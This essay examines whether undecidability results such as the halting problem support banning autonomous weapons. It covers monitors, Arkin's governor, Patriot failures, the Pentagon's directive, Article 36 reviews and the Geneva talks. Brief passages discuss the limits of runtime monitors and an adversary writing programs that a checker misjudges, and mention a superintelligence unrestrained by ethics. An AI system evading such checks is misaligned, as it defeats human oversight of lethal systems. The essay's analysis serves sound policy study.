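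Noto La Diega describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine may detect someone running towards two armed people. To judge the scene correctly, it would have to understand her intent. Even in a remote desert with no apparent civilians, an attack on a column of tanks may endanger wounded soldiers whom the law protects.

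Arkin agrees that telling legitimate targets from others is "no simple task", and that humans find it hard in the fog of war. He expects future robots to do it better than people. This is an empirical claim, and undecidability has no bearing on it. Testing it would require comparing the errors robots and people make across many scenes. A proof that a robot identifies civilians correctly would need an exact description of the images that show a civilian, as in the verification of neural networks, and nobody has one.

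Monitors also have a difficulty with timing. An interlocking can wait until the last moment, since the trolley can't enter the closed track before the points move. But a missile may fly for a minute after launch, and a bus may drive up to the target in that time. The monitor's last chance to block the launch comes before the harm is visible. If the missile can turn away in flight, the monitor has more time. Otherwise it has to predict where people will go, which is not a fact about the program.

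### When standing down costs lives

The methods in this section all default to doing nothing when in doubt. Noto La Diega points out that a weapon that treats everyone as a civilian until it is sure would be much less useful to an army, especially against fighters without uniforms. This drawback seems bearable when the attack can wait. The target may escape, but a commander may find another way.

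When a weapon protects people, they can also die because it fails to fire. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. A rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, so its radar looked for an approaching Iraqi missile in the wrong place and the battery never fired. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In March 2003, another Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing its crew of two. A proof that Patriots never fire on friendly aircraft might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would not have prevented the deaths at Dhahran, where the battery did not fire at all.

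One would therefore like to prove that a defensive weapon always acts when it should. Pérez-Acle shows that this is harder than proving that it obeys a prohibition. He considers the duty to answer every possible request eventually. A finite run will reveal that a program has violated a prohibition, but a program that violates this duty leaves some request unanswered forever, which no finite run can distinguish from a long delay. A program that has answered any number of requests may also fail to answer the next one. He proves that neither the set of programs that fulfil the duty nor the set of those that violate it is semi-decidable.

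A deadline removes part of the problem. If the weapon must respond within ten seconds, a test can reveal a violation, because a weapon that has not responded by then has failed. Proving in advance that a program always meets its deadline is the same kind of problem as proving that it never does something forbidden. Engineers routinely prove that software with a simple structure meets its deadlines.

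A deadline doesn't help a monitor in the same way. Schneider notes that a rule against making anyone wait longer than a fixed time is formally a prohibition, but that a monitor can't enforce every prohibition. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain why it can't enforce this one. They distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three units of time after a failure, because it can block them. But it can't enforce delivery within three units of a request. If nothing has arrived by then, it can terminate the program, but it can't stop the clock.

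A monitor can prevent a weapon from firing for a minute after it loses contact with its commander, but it can't ensure that the weapon intercepts a rocket within ten seconds. To do that, the monitor would have to aim and fire the weapon itself, which would make it a second weapon controller that needs its own proof. Arkin's governor has the same limitation. Its rules include obligations to attack, but it can only suppress or adjust what the control program proposes, so it does nothing when the program proposes nothing.

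Winfield's robot did have a duty to act, and it sometimes failed in that duty even though it faced no undecidable problem. When a single "human" approached the hole, the robot could usually save it. Winfield then sent two towards the hole at the same time. In 14 of 33 trials, the robot switched between them so often that both fell in. It finished every calculation on time, but it changed direction with each new prediction.

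## What follows for weapons policy

Nobody concluded from the failures of Winfield's robot that rescue robots should be illegal. According to premise 5 of the Darmstadt argument, however, nobody should build a weapon that must fail in some cases. The word "must" matters because better engineering can reduce ordinary failures but can't remove one that follows from a theorem.

### What Englert and colleagues recommend

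Englert and colleagues support a ban, writing that their work makes "a strong case" for one and that it would be best never to develop autonomous weapons "or any kind of weapons, for that matter". In their introduction, they say only that such weapons remain very problematic and that states must at least control their development closely.

Englert and colleagues also warn that people will misuse the theorem. A producer owes compensation when a product lacks the promised properties, and a soldier who violates the laws of war faces punishment. An autonomous weapon that kills civilians is both a defective product and, in a sense, the perpetrator, so it is unclear who answers for the deaths. If an unmarked drone crosses a border, the neighbouring country may be unable to find out who sent it or whether anyone meant it to cross. They expect the most powerful users to find this uncertainty attractive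 and to program machines deliberately to test legal limits. A government that got caught could still cite the halting problem and call the killing "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception".

The paper ends with rules for intelligent machines in general, which Englert and colleagues say are not meant to justify autonomous weapons. They start from five principles that a British robotics retreat drew up in September 2010, and want to turn each "should" into a binding requirement:

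- **Identification.** A lethal autonomous weapon carries a distinctive sign that people can recognise at a distance, as the Third Geneva Convention requires of some combatants. Every intelligent machine has a unique ID that names its nation, manufacturer and model.
- **Ownership.** Only governments may own and operate lethal autonomous weapons. Civilians need a licence for other intelligent machines.
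- **Legal custodian.** Each robot has a custodian, registered with a national or international authority, who is responsible for what it does.
- **Type approval.** The authority approves each type of machine, as it would a type of car. The conditions depend on how well the machine can predict events, how it can act on the world, what it can sense or connect to, and how far humans can control it.
- **Proof.** The producer supplies a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.
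- **Signed logs.** The machine keeps a record like an aircraft's flight recorder and signs each entry with a secret key built into its hardware. Anyone can read the entries and verify the signatures, but nobody without the key can forge them.

Only the rule about proofs has much to do with undecidability. The others help establish who is responsible, and they would be just as useful if the halting problem were decidable. Signing the log entries exposes forgeries but not deletions, which numbering the entries would help detect.

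### The press version

KentuckyFC told Slashdot's readers that, according to the researchers, the theorem means "autonomous robots should never be designed to kill or harm humans". The paper contains a similar sentence as the first of the five British principles, but that version ends with "except in the interests of national security", an exception any army could claim. The principle also came from the retreat, not from the theorem. No prohibition follows from a theorem about programs without a moral premise such as premise 5.

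One reader asked whether the proof also makes it impossible to build a purely evil robot. Under the paper's definition of moral behaviour, a perfectly evil robot is possible in the railway story, although a perfectly good one is not. The evil robot tests longer and longer inputs. If one triggers a trap, it releases the engineer and lets her install the software. Otherwise it keeps her locked up and continues testing. It will eventually free every guilty engineer and never free an innocent one. In the convoy story, a perfectly good drone is possible and a perfectly evil one is not, provided the drone has unlimited time. The result depends on which decision has to wait for evidence and has little to do with a machine's capacity for ethics.

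### From "must fail" to "must not build"

Proposition 10 is about a robot whose task is to judge any program someone gives it. Such a robot must fail on some programs. This doesn't mean that a weapon with another task, such as shooting down mortar shells, must fail at anything. Premise 5 therefore applies only to weapons whose makers give them the undecidable task.

Without this restriction, the argument applies to much more than weapons. Another Slashdot reader objected that "by the same logic, computers should not be allowed in any life-critical situation", including hospitals, aircraft and traffic control. Englert and colleagues' main example is itself a civilian railway. A second reader answered that people supervise these systems and can, for example, take a faulty model of defibrillator out of service. That difference is real, but it is not about computability. If supervision makes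 the defibrillator acceptable, then the objection to the weapon is that nobody supervises it, and one can make that objection without the theorem. The argument may also apply to people, since a human guard whose judgement an algorithm could reproduce would have to fail on some programs too.

A more common objection is that a weapon doesn't have to be perfect, only better than a human soldier. One reader compared a thoroughly tested robot with a frightened 18-year-old who hasn't slept for two days and has just seen a friend lose his legs. Others replied that armies buy from the lowest bidder, and that the number of mistakes isn't all that matters. A civilian can see that soldiers are nervous and keep her distance, but she can't predict what will make a robot mistake her for a target. Copies of a robot also share its faults, so one programming error can recur in a thousand places on the same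 day. These are serious reasons to doubt that a lower error rate would be enough. They would apply equally to a weapon whose software had been proved correct, if its sensors or specification were poor.

The law of war doesn't require infallibility either. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Several treaties define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. A checker that judges every program is mathematically impossible, so a state doesn't break the rule on precautions merely by lacking one. But Proposition 10 doesn't make other precautions infeasible, such as calling off an attack or using another weapon.

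The step from "must fail" to "must not build" is sound for one kind of weapon, a drone that has to reach a verdict on any program it finds and kills people based on that verdict. An enemy who knows the drone's checker can write programs that it will misjudge, and neither more testing nor a faster computer will prevent this. That is a good reason not to build such a drone, but it is a much narrower conclusion than a ban on autonomous weapons.

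### Promises and the burden of proof

The theorem is more useful for refuting promises. If a manufacturer claims that its robot will always find the right option when there is one, a single counterexample refutes the claim, even a contrived one. Englert and colleagues say they are arguing against "rather blatant claims" that people sometimes make when they promote these weapons.

It is less clear that the leading researchers made such claims. Fleischman's *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* quotes Arkin as saying, "We want to do better than people, to ultimately save more lives." Arkin's claim is about error rates, so a theorem about all programs can't refute it.

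Fleischman, who teaches computing at Villanova University, nevertheless considers Arkin's governor impossible and wants computer scientists to condemn the project. His reason differs from the Darmstadt one. He relies on a paper by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who follow the logician Arthur Prior in arguing that a formal system for all moral reasoning would need a complete description of the moral rules and the situation, in effect "a God's eye view". Combat changes too quickly for anyone to supply such a description. But Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that people may be able to formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Arkin's governor needs only part of ethics, because it only has to veto certain attacks. Fleischman's argument is therefore strong against a robot meant to replace a soldier's whole judgement, but weaker against a veto in a narrow setting.

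He also describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He blames this partly on software that gave the airliner a tracking label recently used for a fighter. Most of the crew had data that identified the flight correctly, but none of them would question the computer. Fleischman takes the case as a warning against trusting software, but it is equally a reason not to assume that a human in the loop will catch the software's mistakes.

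Regulators can also make impossible promises. Proposition 10 shows that an authority can't guarantee a correct verdict on every program that manufacturers submit. It can, however, promise to check any *proof* that a manufacturer submits, which leaves the manufacturer to find the evidence. This is the best policy argument the theorem supports, and the Darmstadt rule on proofs follows it. The conclusion isn't new, though. Aviation authorities have long required manufacturers to show that an aircraft is safe, without appealing to the halting problem.

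### "Provably unavoidable"

If a weapon fires on an ambulance, Proposition 10 doesn't imply that the particular program it ran had to do so. The weapon's makers could have written the program differently or put a simple test before the command to fire. The proposition therefore wouldn't support a government that offered the excuse Englert and colleagues predicted, that such a tragedy was bound to happen sometime because no algorithm can judge every program.

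The excuse also doesn't apply once the weapon has executed the marked instruction, because a harmful run then exists and a tester who simulated enough runs would have found it. No general method can confirm that every harmless program is harmless, but in those cases there is no harm to excuse. The minister may reply that the search would have taken centuries. That could well be true, but then the army knew it had no answer when it deployed the weapon.

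When a checker abstains, people still have to decide whether to field the weapon. A building inspector who can't establish that a balcony will hold doesn't open it to the public. Similarly, a checker's inability to decide every program doesn't excuse fielding one that nobody has shown to be safe. In many cases undecidability would be irrelevant anyway, because the harm would come from a camera that failed to recognise the red cross or a specification that didn't mention ambulances.

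Englert and colleagues rightly call the excuse a misconstrued reference to the theorem, but their own wording makes the excuse easier to use. Their "Manifesto" states that computer science "rigorously proves" that autonomous weapons can't always act morally. If this were true of every such weapon, a minister could quote it as readily as a campaigner for a ban. Both leave out that the theorem rules out a method for judging *all* programs.

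A government may still have a legitimate defence that it took every feasible precaution and something went wrong anyway. The strength of that defence depends on the precautions. Proofs and signed logs would help a court judge them, and a registered custodian would mean that someone has to appear before the court.

### Whether the law can fill the gap

Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, applies the halting problem to laws that would require AI systems to follow ethical norms. Brennan argues that neither developers nor regulators have an effective procedure to determine in advance whether any given system will consistently comply. They can determine this for some systems on some inputs, "just not all the time". Brennan's argument is more careful than the press version of the Darmstadt argument because it allows that people can check some systems.

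Brennan is so far pessimistic about whether the legal system can "fill the gap" when computation fails. It is unclear which liability rules should apply to the use and misuse of AI, and how they would work in specific cases. Current proposals may also violate the ethical norm that decisions should be explainable. Brennan also worries that legal rules would be ineffective against a superintelligence unrestrained by ethical norms.

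These problems with liability for weapons are mainly legal and political. They don't come from the halting problem, because a court doesn't have to predict what a program will do on every input. It only has to establish what one program did on one occasion, and if the log is complete, experts can often find out by replaying the inputs. One legal obstacle comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court protected contractors from liability for design faults in military equipment if they followed the government's reasonably precise specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. An exact specification for a weapon's software might then give its maker a stronger defence and leave the responsibility with a government that is hard to sue. Liability also comes too late for the people in the ambulance, so although it can give makers a reason to check their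 software, it can't replace checking.

### The American directive

The current rules for autonomous weapons rely on testing and human judgement. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. Its guidelines aim "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The causes it lists include coding errors, cyber attacks and enemy infiltration of industry. The last of these is the danger in the Darmstadt story, where a ministry buys components from a foreign company. Minimising the probability of failure means accepting that some risk may remain, so the directive doesn't rest on premise 4, which requires a correct answer in every case.

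The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapon must also go through "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests, which together should provide "sufficient confidence" in it. This wording doesn't require a proof, because engineers use "verification" for anything from a code review to a formal proof. The Department of Defense also expects a weapon to have shown appropriate performance "under realistic conditions". Such tests can reveal a great deal about sensors and tactics, which no proof about software covers, but they are poor at finding harmful behavior that occurs only under a condition the testers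 didn't think of.

The directive's appeal to human judgement is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that it still does not explain "appropriate levels". An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The revision clarified, among other things, which weapons senior officials must give an extra review before development and again before fielding.

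President Trump ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update. The 2023 clause on human judgement was still in force when the order came out, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The memorandum also calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and for agencies to test its security and reliability. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a legal analysis, warns that the update could radically change the American approach.

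Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April. The doctrine describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although an official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A person who only monitors faces the same difficulty as a run-time monitor, because she must recognise the harm while she can still prevent it. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field cheap unmanned systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial operational capability by October 2027.

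### Legal reviews and the Red Cross

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes closest to the inspector's question. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewers only have to judge the weapon's normal, expected use, although the literal wording would require an answer for every input and every battlefield. They needn't foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

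In an Article 36 review, a state assesses one weapon under stated conditions, and it can decline to adopt a weapon that it can't assess. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, so reviewers can use proofs, test results or the manufacturer's documents. The state doesn't have to publish their conclusions. So although the legal duty is strict, the value of a review depends on how much evidence and time the reviewers are given.

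The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memorandum of 28 September 2026, under which lawyers should complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Ten days may be plenty for a device that jams radio signals, but it would be enough for a learned targeting system only if the maker delivered most of the analysis with the weapon.

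The ICRC is more concerned with predictability. After the review conference in November 2026, it urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its 2021 position paper described unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

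Neither unpredictability nor undecidability implies the other. All questions about the outputs of a neural network with fixed weights and limited memory are decidable, but the network may still behave in ways nobody expected in unfamiliar weather. Conversely, an inspector can predict that the engineer's switch software will behave harmlessly for the next million steps even if nobody knows what it will do eventually. The ICRC also asks about effects, which depend on people and terrain as well as software. A News explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This would remain true even if someone had proved its program correct.

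### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. They haven't agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but in 2026 a group of governmental experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible set of rules. The group left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

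The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports diplomats as saying that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. Some observers now think states should prepare to negotiate outside the treaty.

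The experts' drafts from 2024 onwards relied mainly on human judgement and control suited to the context of use. Supporters of binding rules argue in similar terms. The UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and worries about accountability. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign Englert and colleagues mentioned in 2014, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

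No party appears to have invoked undecidability in Geneva or in the American debate, which is understandable. A delegate who cited the halting problem would have to explain why it counts against weapons but not against railway switches, and opponents could reply that the treaty should require checkable software. The arguments about accountability and human control don't have this weakness, because they apply even to a weapon whose program is easy to analyse.

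### What a rule-maker can take from the theorem

Nobody cites Proposition 10 in these debates, but it bears on how to write a rule for approving weapons. If the maker must supply a proof, someone has to decide what the proof should establish. The Darmstadt rules leave this specification to the producer, which is a mistake, because a producer could write a weak one and prove that the software meets it. In Necula and Lee's scheme for proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes the rule, and a weapons authority should do the same. The authority should also treat the code's origin as irrelevant to the proof. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes comparable Pentagon guidance that came into effect in September 2026. The guidance treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical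 function.

Every sound checker sometimes gives no answer, so a rule also has to cover those cases. Before approval, the safe default is to refuse. The American memorandum on counter-drone weapons makes refusal harder. Whoever rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, commanders should weigh the risk of delay, and approvers are to issue interim approvals when tests point to "low or manageable risk". This may be reasonable for a device that protects soldiers from drones, because a delay can kill them, but it would be much harder to justify for a weapon that selects people as targets.

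Directive 3000.09 already has a rule for uncertain cases in combat. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. For an attack drone, this is a sensible equivalent of abstaining. It doesn't help a Patriot battery that has seconds to intercept a missile, so for those cases the rule-makers have to decide in advance which error they would rather risk.

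Updates are another difficulty, because a proof about one version of a program doesn't cover the next. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon changes the way it operates, for example through machine learning. The counter-drone memorandum forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. But no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so a reviewer can't always rely on software to determine whether a change is material. A cruder rule that is easier to apply could require a new proof for any change to the part of the program that controls firing, but not for changes to other parts, as long as a proven barrier such as seL4 separates them. Banning all changes would be simpler still, but people can die when a fix is missing. The software that corrected the Patriot's clock error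 reached Dhahran on 26 February 1991, the day after the missile hit the barracks.

Keeping the task narrow may be the most effective choice. To protect civilians, the ICRC wants limits on what autonomous weapons target and on where and for how long they operate. Such limits also make the software easier to check. If a weapon switches itself off after an hour and always restarts from the same stored state, a trap that needs more than an hour of computation can never go off. A trap that waits for a certain date can't go off either, unless the program can read a calendar. Whether the weapon ever does harm is then decidable, because only one hour of operation has to be checked, although the number of possible sensor readings in that hour is still enormous.

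*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, shows how the task could grow instead. It argues that the drone that delivers the explosive is no longer the whole weapon, and that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If regulators accept this, they will have to review a much larger program with many more sources of input. But leaving that software out would be worse, because it makes the decisions that the review is about.

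Even the drone in the Darmstadt convoy story could have a narrower task. Regulators could approve certain autopilot programs after checking the makers' proofs, and the drone would only have to compare a car's program with the approved versions. It can always do this in finite time, whatever program the terrorists have installed. But a mismatch wouldn't show that the program is malicious, since the owner might have installed harmless software of his own. It would be a reason to stop and inspect the car, but not to kill the people in it.
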